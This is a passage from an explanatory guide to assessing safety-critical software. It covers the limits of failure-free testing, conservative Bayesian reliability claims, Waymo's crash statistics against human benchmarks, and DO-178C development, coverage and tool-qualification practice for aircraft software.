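In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) defended redoing a worked example as a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. The comparison is also weaker because people who had developed or promoted STPA carried it out, and because a textbook example is probably less thorough than a manufacturer's real analysis.

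*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a broader trial that the FAA later sponsored. About 20 experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the UN's aviation agency learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers then compared the results with problems found in service, which they had withheld from the participants until then. The participants had found real flaws that the original teams had missed.

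That is better evidence than a textbook example, but the findings come from participant surveys, and the report gives no count of what each method found or missed. Thomas and Van Houdt also note that STPA teams usually need an experienced facilitator, and that nobody in the trial used the method on a full certification project. Thomas is a co-author of the handbook. Evidence from cars is less favourable to STPA, which produced similar results to a traditional analysis of failure modes on a forward collision avoidance system.

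STPA produces no failure rates, so it cannot replace the fault tree where an applicant must show a rate of 1 in a billion. It is most useful where fault trees cannot give a number, as with most software errors.

### Writing requirements that somebody can check

Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* gives an example of a typical safety requirement: unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 must happen on fewer than 5 in a billion flights, or one in a billion per hour over a five-hour flight. Programmers can't implement a target rate directly, so engineers have to turn it into statements about what the software must do, and each statement should be verifiable.

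A requirement is verifiable if somebody can describe, before the software exists, a test, analysis or inspection that will settle whether the software meets it. *DesCert* (2022), which describes a research project on designing software for certification, also expects requirements to be consistent and complete, and to comply with the system's requirements and trace back to them. Here is a bad requirement for the invented brakes:

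> The system shall respond quickly to the pilot and shall not brake unexpectedly during take-off.

It combines two requirements, so a test could pass one half and fail the other. A tester cannot know how fast "quickly" is, or who has to be surprised for braking to be "unexpected". Two better versions would be:

> While either thrust lever is at or above the take-off setting, the brake controller shall keep the automatic brake command at zero.
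>
> When the pilot presses a brake pedal more than 10 millimetres, the brake controller shall remove the automatic brake command within 100 milliseconds.

A tester can now set the levers, vary the speed and every other input, and look for any command above zero. But the requirement may still be wrong. For example, pilots who abandon a take-off pull the levers back and want the brakes at once. Someone who knows how pilots fly therefore has to confirm that the rule fits every case.

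The new wording also reveals that no requirement covers what to do if a lever's two position sensors disagree. The software team decides that the controller should then assume the lever is at the take-off setting, since this prevents unwanted braking. Engineers call this a derived requirement because it comes from a design decision rather than from a higher-level requirement.

If a sensor drifts out of position during the flight, this rule means the aircraft will land without automatic brakes, perhaps on a short, wet runway. The rule looks cautious to the programmers, who may not know how serious this is, and their own tests will pass. Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction* explains that derived requirements must go back to the system and safety engineers for this reason. The safety analysts might accept the rule if the controller warns the pilots before landing, but they would then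 have to consider how this new warning function could fail.

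## How much failure-free testing can prove

Suppose engineers run a program for 1,000 hours and it never fails. The program may never fail in the future either, but one that fails every 2,000 hours on average would also pass this test about 61 percent of the time. Engineers can use statistics to calculate how long a test must run without failure before luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

### The zero-failure rule

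If the program fails at a constant average rate of r per hour and the test follows the operational profile, the chance of a failure in each of n short, equal intervals of a t-hour test is about rt/n. The chance of no failure in the whole test is therefore (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rt) as the intervals get shorter.

Engineers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of passing a program that just misses the target. That chance, exp(−rt), falls to 0.05 when rt is about 3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in N hours therefore takes about 3N hours of testing without a failure. The table applies this rule to the FAA's limits for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

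| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Running many units in parallel helps only if a failure is equally likely at any hour. In 2015 the FAA warned that the generator control units on a Boeing 787 could all shut down at once after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter in their software would overflow. Testing a thousand units for three hours each would not reveal such a fault.

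A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3N hours to about 4.7N. In practice the developers will fix the fault, and the corrected program is, strictly speaking, a new one. Its failure-free hours restart at zero because the repair may have introduced another fault.

Confidence of 95 percent means that a program that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular program meets the target, which also depends on how good the program was likely to be before testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, this observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing.

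### Why debugging and faster tests rarely help

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. That requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli, both NASA engineers, thought a project could rarely afford more than ten units.

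Reliability growth models do not remove the need for very long testing, because somebody still has to find each fault before removing it. Such a model is a formula fitted to the failures found so far, and it predicts how reliable the program will become as developers remove more faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to show up. For the other programs the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that a trend seen over six repairs continues until the program reaches the target.

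Testing takes much less time for systems that receive few inputs in use and can process them quickly in a test. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs per second, or at least 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, and any of them could trigger a failure. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test one every tenth of a second, the average wait for the first failure drops to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it drops to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with infrequent inputs usually need more computing time for each one, and that someone or something has to check every output.

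Reactor protection comes closest to this favourable case because the software only has to act when something goes wrong in the reactor. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British guideline from the early 1990s under which such software could not be assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure rule, about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support that figure. Running them at one a minute would take about three weeks. The plant also relies on separate safeguards to meet its overall safety target.

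*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator still asks for independent confidence-building measures, including statistical testing, in addition to evidence of good development. Aviation regulators accept evidence about the development process instead of a statistical demonstration.

### Separately written versions of a program

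Another idea is to build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable programs. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet engineers would only have to test each version for a failure rate of one in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the system's chance of failure could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour.

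Knight and Leveson's experiment tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs each, and the versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs. Based on the number of joint failures, they rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

Algirdas Avižienis and other advocates of the technique objected that the programmers were students and had not followed the design rules intended to keep versions different. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had never concluded that multiple versions were useless. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments also contradicted that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that several versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would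 imply.

Better programmers and stricter rules might well reduce the number of shared errors, but an experiment cannot show that they reduce it enough. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A test lasting a hundred years would probably still show no joint failure. Experiments can therefore refute independence in unreliable programs, where joint failures are common enough to count, but cannot confirm it in very reliable ones.

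### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as how carefully the developers worked and how similar products have performed. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such prior beliefs with test results. It normally requires a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the unjustified details can determine the conclusion.

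*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the basis for what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. Instead of specifying a full prior distribution, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the result from the least favourable one.

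Suppose a hypothetical shutdown system must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Before testing, the engineers are 80 percent sure that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 80 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate consistent with their belief. It puts the other 20 percent just above 1 in 1,000, because a system that only just misses the target is the most likely to pass the tests by luck. The engineers then run 1,750 tests without a failure.

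| | System fails 1 in 10,000 | System fails just over 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the tests | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of passing all 1,750 tests | 84% | 17% |
| Belief multiplied by chance | 0.672 | 0.035 |
| Belief after the tests | 95% | 5% |

The last row comes from dividing each product by the sum of the two. The engineers can be 95 percent sure that the system meets its target after little more than half of the 3,000 tests the zero-failure rule requires. If they had been only 20 percent sure at the start, they would have needed about 4,800 tests. No number of tests could justify a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, because the least favourable prior assigns no probability to values below that.

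The result is only as reliable as the initial 80 percent, which is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n earlier projects. An observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 percent after ten successes. Even that figure holds only if the new project resembles the earlier ones and all ten products are known to have met their targets.

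When the target failure probability is very low, a small doubt about whether it has been met can account for most of the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an assessor who is 99 percent sure that an aircraft has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight. If the assessor is wrong, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Allowing for both possibilities, the risk on the next flight is up to 0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the 1 percent doubt, so lowering the claimed figure to one in a trillion with the same confidence would barely change the risk.

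Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative, or least favourable, only for a particular claim and a particular statistical model. For example, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a failure rate may overestimate the chance of surviving the next thousand demands.

### Confidence bootstrapping

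A company about to put ten vehicles on the road for a month needs to know at this stage whether those ten are likely to operate safely for that month, not whether a million would be safe for 20 years. If the ten vehicles do operate safely, their record supports a somewhat larger deployment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this confidence bootstrapping, and use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how large each step can be.

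In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. The table shows how high this probability must be to give 95 percent confidence that the next period will pass without an accident.

| Length of the next period, compared with accident-free operation so far | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
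| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

An assessor who gives the system only even odds of being free of dangerous faults can still justify predicting failure-free operation for a short period beyond the existing record. But to justify a prediction covering a hundred times the length of that record, the assessor must already have almost as much confidence as the prediction claims, so the record adds almost nothing.

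The periods in the table measure total operation by all vehicles, so a growing fleet reaches the end of them sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five industrial vehicles run for two years without an accident, and the assessor is 92 percent sure that they have no dangerous fault. This record supports 95 percent confidence for five times as much further operation, which would take the five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the period shrinks to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year lengthens the period to about 15 months.

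Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that aircraft certification works this way, though regulators don't describe it that way. Flight tests cover perhaps 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion. The tests and the development evidence only need to justify flying a small fleet for the first six months or so, and that fleet's record then helps to justify the next six months. The argument explains how aviation can have a good record without anyone ever demonstrating a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but it was a proposal to be tested, and nobody knew how likely software at each DAL was to be fault-free. It also implies that early passengers carry more of the risk. The 737 MAX first crashed after about 17 months in service.

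### Failure logs without failure types

All these methods depend on accurate operational records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a component failed but not how. Its example is a driverless car's monitor, which either accepts the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by failing to intervene when there is.

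As long as the monitor never fails, a log that omits failure types supports the same claims as one that records them. This changes after the first failure. Suppose the monitor fails once after an assessor has reached 95 percent confidence in it, based on about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor would need about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain that confidence, by this calculation. If the log does record the type, the assessor would need about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Without evidence that even a good monitor will sometimes make each type of error, no number of further correct decisions would be enough.

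Knowing the type of a failure can reduce confidence in the monitor, because a cautious assessor must then consider the possibility that a good monitor would practically never make this particular error. If so, the failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot take that possibility into account. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every combination of types that the log allows and use the lowest result.

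The size of these gaps depends on extreme priors and illustrative numbers, so they don't measure how over-optimistic any real assessment is. But they refute the common assumption that a worst-case calculation makes up for poor records. Recording the type of each failure from the start takes much less work than trying to reconstruct it later.

### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher. Strigini (2021) converts this to 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour.

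Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10 percent sure would need 476 million. Confidence as high as 90 percent could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about this for cars on public roads, where hazards can be hard to detect and escape.

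Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered almost exactly RAND's distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police records of human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
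|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The difference in injuries is too large to be due to chance. Waymo's percentages imply about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with the more than 1,000 predicted by the benchmark. They imply about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with 58. The true reduction in these serious crashes is uncertain because there were so few, but even the low end of the plausible range is about 85 percent.

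The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo pools with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025, although in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. Two deaths over this distance are compatible with any rate up to about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human average. A large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to demonstrate one. Showing a death rate 20 percent below the human one would take about 5 billion miles by RAND's method.

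### The dispute over comparison groups

Since the injury counts are large, the argument is about whether the human drivers in the benchmark are the right comparison. Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This national estimate may not fit the cities where Waymo operates, but without the adjustment Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

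Location matters more. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. The reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix, and the overall figure depends on how well the adjustment works. The benchmark also averages all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a city would need a different comparison to find out whether Waymo is safer than its professional taxi drivers.

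*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so comparing injuries per mile somewhat favors Waymo. Empty cars can't be the main reason for Waymo's lower injury rate, though, because Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who are outside the car.

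In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 percent fewer for Waymo, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there. Both could be right, because the two analyses cover different amounts of driving. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but IIHS and Waymo both found a large reduction.

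### Records from earlier software and other cities

The zero-failure rule assumes a system that does not change, but Waymo changed its software and added cities while accumulating those miles. Its record is an average over many versions, and the current version may be better or worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far an earlier version's record can count towards a new version. Suppose the earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough under their assumptions to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent about 170 million, much more than the earlier version drove. The same numbers apply if the software stays the same but the cars move to a new city.

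*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for a vehicle that moves to new driving conditions. In its example, the assessor starts 80 percent sure that the vehicle met its target under the old conditions and 90 percent sure that the new ones are no harder. After 200 failure-free test scenarios under the new conditions, confidence in the vehicle is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to 90 percent, and more would add very little.

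A company that updates its software every few weeks cannot drive 19 million miles between releases, let alone 170 million, so it has to show by other means that each update is no worse than the version it replaces. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check. It says it uses a separate safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to judge whether its cars are ready for the road.

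## Developing and verifying aircraft software under DO-178C

Since testing cannot confirm the strictest failure rates, DO-178C requires evidence about how the software was developed. It lists the objectives this evidence must satisfy, such as that the source code complies with its requirements. For each objective, it suggests activities and specifies which documents should contain the evidence. Only the objectives are binding, and an applicant may replace the activities with others if the certification authority agrees. The activities can also be done in any order. A team may even write the code before the requirements, as long as it can eventually show that they match.

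### Plans and requirements

A project starts with the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), in which the applicant explains what the software does, what level it has and how the team will meet each objective. Four more plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. For Levels A to C, the team also writes standards for its requirements, design and code.

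The FAA lets a company keep using its processes for DO-178B, the previous edition, on new projects if it has already used them at the same software level or higher on a certified product and knows of no deficiencies in them. A company that does this may not claim that the software satisfies DO-178C.

High-level requirements describe what the software does as seen from outside. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. The invented brake controller, for example, should warn the pilots if they will have to land without automatic brakes. A high-level requirement might be:

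> When automatic braking is not available for landing, the brake controller shall show the "no automatic brakes" warning within one second.

One of the low-level requirements beneath it might be:

> The warning function shall return TRUE if the landing gear is down and a thrust lever's two position sensors disagree, or if the controller has failed its self-test. Otherwise it shall return FALSE.

The team records links, called traces, in both directions between each system requirement, the two levels of software requirements, the code and the tests. If somebody changes how the controller compares the sensors, the traces show which tests to repeat. If a piece of code traces to no requirement, the team has to explain why it is there.

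These links are often not one to one. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, president of the aircraft software verification company Verocel, explains that one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, and one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. Verocel adds a written explanation to every link that isn't obvious, because auditors kept asking about such links.

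### Reviews and tests

Reviewers check each set of requirements against the one above it, and the code against the low-level requirements. At the higher software levels, many of these checks require independence, meaning that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, must do them. Quality assurance staff separately check that the team is following its plans.

Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Romanski warns against tools that generate tests by analysing the code, because such tests may only confirm that the code does what it does. If the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", the generated test will take the result of "or" as correct, and the code will pass.

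Some tests use normal inputs. Others check robustness, for example by feeding in a physically impossible lever position. Verocel tests every function inside the complete program that will fly, so the tests use the real connections between functions.

Engineers use analysis where testing would be inconclusive. For example, they have to establish the longest time each task can take, but no test is certain to produce the worst case. Establishing this time is harder on multicore processors because the cores compete for memory and other shared hardware.

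### Coverage of statements, decisions and conditions

DO-178C gives testers a measure of when they have tested enough. While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they execute. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, to evaluate to true at least once and false at least once.

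Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition, an elementary true-or-false part of a decision, can change the outcome by itself. In the warning function, the decision is "(A and B) or C", where A means that the landing gear is down, B that the lever sensors disagree, and C that the controller has failed its self-test. Four tests are enough for MC/DC, although the inputs have eight possible combinations.

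| Test | A: gear down | B: sensors disagree | C: self-test failed | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so this pair shows that A independently affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

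The more conditions a decision has, the more tests MC/DC saves compared with testing every combination. LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a toolmaker's briefing, gives the example of a decision with six conditions, which has 64 combinations but needs only seven tests for MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes a five-step method that evaluators can use to check a claim of MC/DC without a coverage tool.

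Suppose the programmer forgot B and C, so the warning comes on whenever the gear is down. Test 1 alone achieves statement coverage of the line that turns on the warning, and tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage. The faulty program passes both tests but fails test 3, which MC/DC requires.

But tests that satisfy MC/DC can still miss faults. If the programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote "A and (B or C)", the program would pass all four tests, even though it would give no warning of a failed self-test while the gear is up. The testers could instead have isolated C by pairing test 2 with a test in which the gear is up, the sensors disagree and the self-test has failed. The faulty program would fail that test. Both sets of four tests satisfy MC/DC, so the criterion alone doesn't determine which faults the tests will find.

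Of the 255 wrong ways to assign outcomes to the eight combinations, 127 would pass test 1, 63 would pass tests 1 and 2, and 15 would pass all four tests. Programmers don't make all these mistakes equally often, so these counts are a rough measure of how much each criterion adds.

### What uncovered code reveals

If the team has tested every requirement and some code has still not run, there are several possible explanations.

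| Explanation | Example in the brake controller | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Nobody tested what happens when a sensor reads below zero, though a requirement covers it | Adds the test |
| Missing requirement | The code ignores sensor glitches shorter than 10 milliseconds, which is necessary, but nobody wrote it down | Writes and reviews the requirement, then tests it |
| Dead code | A routine remains for a sensor that the project dropped | Removes it |
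| Unintended function | The code cancels the warning after 30 seconds, which nobody asked for | Removes it, or sends it to the safety engineers as a new requirement |

A coverage tool cannot distinguish the 10-millisecond filter from the 30-second cancellation, so somebody who knows the aircraft has to decide which one belongs there. A tester who simply adds tests to execute the missing lines will reach 100 percent coverage and hide the problem.

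Some code, such as functions for mechanics, has requirements but should never run in flight. The team may keep this deactivated code if they show that it cannot start by accident.

Full code coverage does not show that the code is complete, because a coverage tool cannot detect missing code. It also provides little information about a neural network, because almost any input executes all the code.

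### What changes from Level D to Level A

DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. Level E has none.

| Level | Objectives | Requiring independence | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | Checked high-level requirements, tests of all of them, configuration management |
| C | 62 | 5 | Low-level requirements, reviews of design and code, statement coverage |
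| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage, more checks of the requirements and design, independent verification |
| A | 71 | 30 | MC/DC, checks on machine code that the compiler added, more independence |

Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, gives the same numbers of objectives but says that 33, 21, 8 and 5 of them require independence. These figures are probably too high. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA analysis of DO-178C, lists 13 verification objectives that require independence at Level B. The five for quality assurance bring the total to 18, not 21. Rapita's figures are three too high at every level, perhaps because they include the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority.

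The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, developers do not have to write low-level requirements or review the source code, and the FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design. Level C also introduces a check that the tests exercise data coupling (one component's dependence on data from another) and control coupling (one component's influence on whether another runs).

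Level A adds only two objectives to Level B. One is MC/DC. The other requires the team to verify the correctness of any machine code that the compiler inserts and that does not correspond to a line of source code, such as a check that an index stays within an array.

### Configuration control, problem reports and audits

Configuration management tracks which versions of the requirements, code, tests and results belong together. The team labels every version and periodically freezes a consistent set, called a baseline. After that, changes to the baseline need authorisation, and the team records each fault, its analysis and its correction in a problem report.

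All of this applies even at Level D. Holloway and Graydon explain that without unambiguous labels, nobody could tell whether a test result belongs to the version that will fly. The team must also control its compiler, because a different version may turn the same source code into a slightly different program. It must also ensure that only authorised versions of the software are loaded onto an aircraft.

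The FAA or its designees audit the project at four points, called stages of involvement. Andersen and Romanski, in *Verification of Safety-critical Software*, describe them roughly as follows:

1. When the plans are ready, the auditors check that following them would satisfy every objective.
2. When about half the requirements, design and code exist and have passed review, they look for problems while these are still cheap to fix.
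3. When development is complete and about half the verification is done, they examine the tests and results.
4. When all the evidence exists, they assess whether it is ready for final approval.

The timing of the mid-project reviews is negotiable. At the end, the applicant submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which records what the team did and how it complied.

### Qualifying tools

A tool needs qualification if the team relies on its output instead of checking it. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the harm the tool could do and on the level of the aircraft software.

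| Effect of a faulty tool | Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could put an error into the flight software | Code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the team uses its result to skip other work as well | Code analyser that replaces some robustness tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could only miss an error | Coverage tool | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

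TQL-1 takes about as much work as Level A flight software, so most teams prefer to verify a compiler's output rather than qualify the compiler. Teams face the same choice with a language model that writes code. A proof tool falls in the second row if its proofs replace tests, which DO-333, the formal methods supplement, allows.

To qualify a tool at TQL-5, the team defines what it needs the tool to do and shows that the installed tool does it, without needing the vendor's design documents or source code. Vendors sell ready-made tests and documents for this, but the authority accepts a tool only for a particular project.

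### Bringing in a prototype

A prototype usually comes with almost none of these records. The team can recreate them from the code, rewrite the software, or isolate it and assign it a lower software level.

Recreating the records is called reverse engineering, and DO-178C permits it. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016), a study for the FAA, surveyed developers and certifiers of aircraft software. Of the 162 who replied, 40 percent had worked on a project that used reverse engineering. Developers reported that certifiers initially rejected fewer than 5 percent of these projects and that only one never won approval. Most of the more than 3,500 people surveyed did not reply, so successful projects may be overrepresented. In addition, 18 percent of certifiers said they rejected any project containing reverse engineering. A team should therefore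 describe its approach openly in the PSAC.

The main danger is that the new requirements merely restate the code. If the code contains the misplaced brackets from the warning example, an engineer who copies its logic into a low-level requirement will copy the fault too, and every test will pass. Romanski and colleagues therefore consider it essential to have experts who know what the system should do. The team first puts the code under configuration control, then works upwards to low-level and high-level requirements. At each step the team looks for functions that are missing, superfluous or wrong, and the experts compare the result with what the aircraft needs.

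Romanski and colleagues also analysed 13 reverse-engineering projects at Verocel, with about 250,000 lines of code, nearly all at Level A or B. Customers had already debugged and informally tested this code, so it was in a similar state to a good prototype. Verocel still found 1,464 serious errors in it, or about six per thousand lines. An error counted as serious if the team had to fix it or justify leaving it. Errors in requirements and other documents brought the total to 2,064 serious problems. Engineers found 54 percent of these while studying the code to write the missing records.

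Rewriting is often better if the prototype depends on a library without source code, uses memory unpredictably, or has a structure that nobody can explain. The old code is still useful for working out what the requirements should be.

Isolation relies on partitioning, in which the operating system gives each program its own memory and processor time so that a faulty program cannot disturb the others. A prototype that predicts brake wear for the mechanics, with only minor effects if it is wrong, could run at Level D next to the Level A brake controller, provided that the partitioning itself meets Level A. A prototype that commands the brakes would still need Level A however well the team isolates it, because its own output could be dangerous.

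### Cost and duration

Companies rarely publish what it costs to certify their software, and the five to nine years the FAA gives for certifying a new aircraft type cover much more than software. In the late 1990s the FAA appointed a team to look for ways to reduce cost and delay. Participants in the team's first workshop raised more than 200 concerns (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999, *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*). Some questioned whether certain required activities were effective, and whether DO-178B achieved more than other accepted industry practices. These concerns show where companies thought they were wasting money, but they don't show how much was wasted.

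Verocel's records imply roughly 4,100 problem reports for 250,000 lines of code, or one for every 60 lines. About half of the reports were for serious problems. If each report took four hours to analyse, correct and check, this work alone would take about ten person-years.

A better-documented figure comes from Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson, who reported in 2000 that MC/DC took about 40 percent of the total testing time for the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite.

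### Whether MC/DC finds additional faults

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Some also doubt that it finds anything good functional tests would miss.

Dupuy and Leveson ran functional tests on the satellite software, then added tests to achieve MC/DC. The added tests found important errors that the functional tests had missed, including some that a weaker coverage criterion would not have exposed. This is good evidence that MC/DC can help, but it comes from one program, and the benefit depends on how thorough the functional tests were.

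In 2015 Gregory Gay and colleagues published a less favourable result. They compared tests generated by tools to satisfy MC/DC or other coverage criteria with the same number of random tests. The random tests often found as many faults, and sometimes more. Coverage worked better as a supplement to tests chosen in another way. The result supports DO-178C's rule that tests should come from requirements, with coverage used only to measure what those tests missed. It is a strong objection to generating tests just to reach the required percentage.

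At Verocel, coverage analysis found 87 of the 2,064 serious problems, or 4 percent, while engineers found 77 percent by reading and reviewing. The 4 percent figure does not separate MC/DC from simpler coverage, and a low share is partly to be expected because the check comes late. Still, 87 is a lot of serious problems if they would otherwise have reached an aircraft.

### The argument behind the objectives

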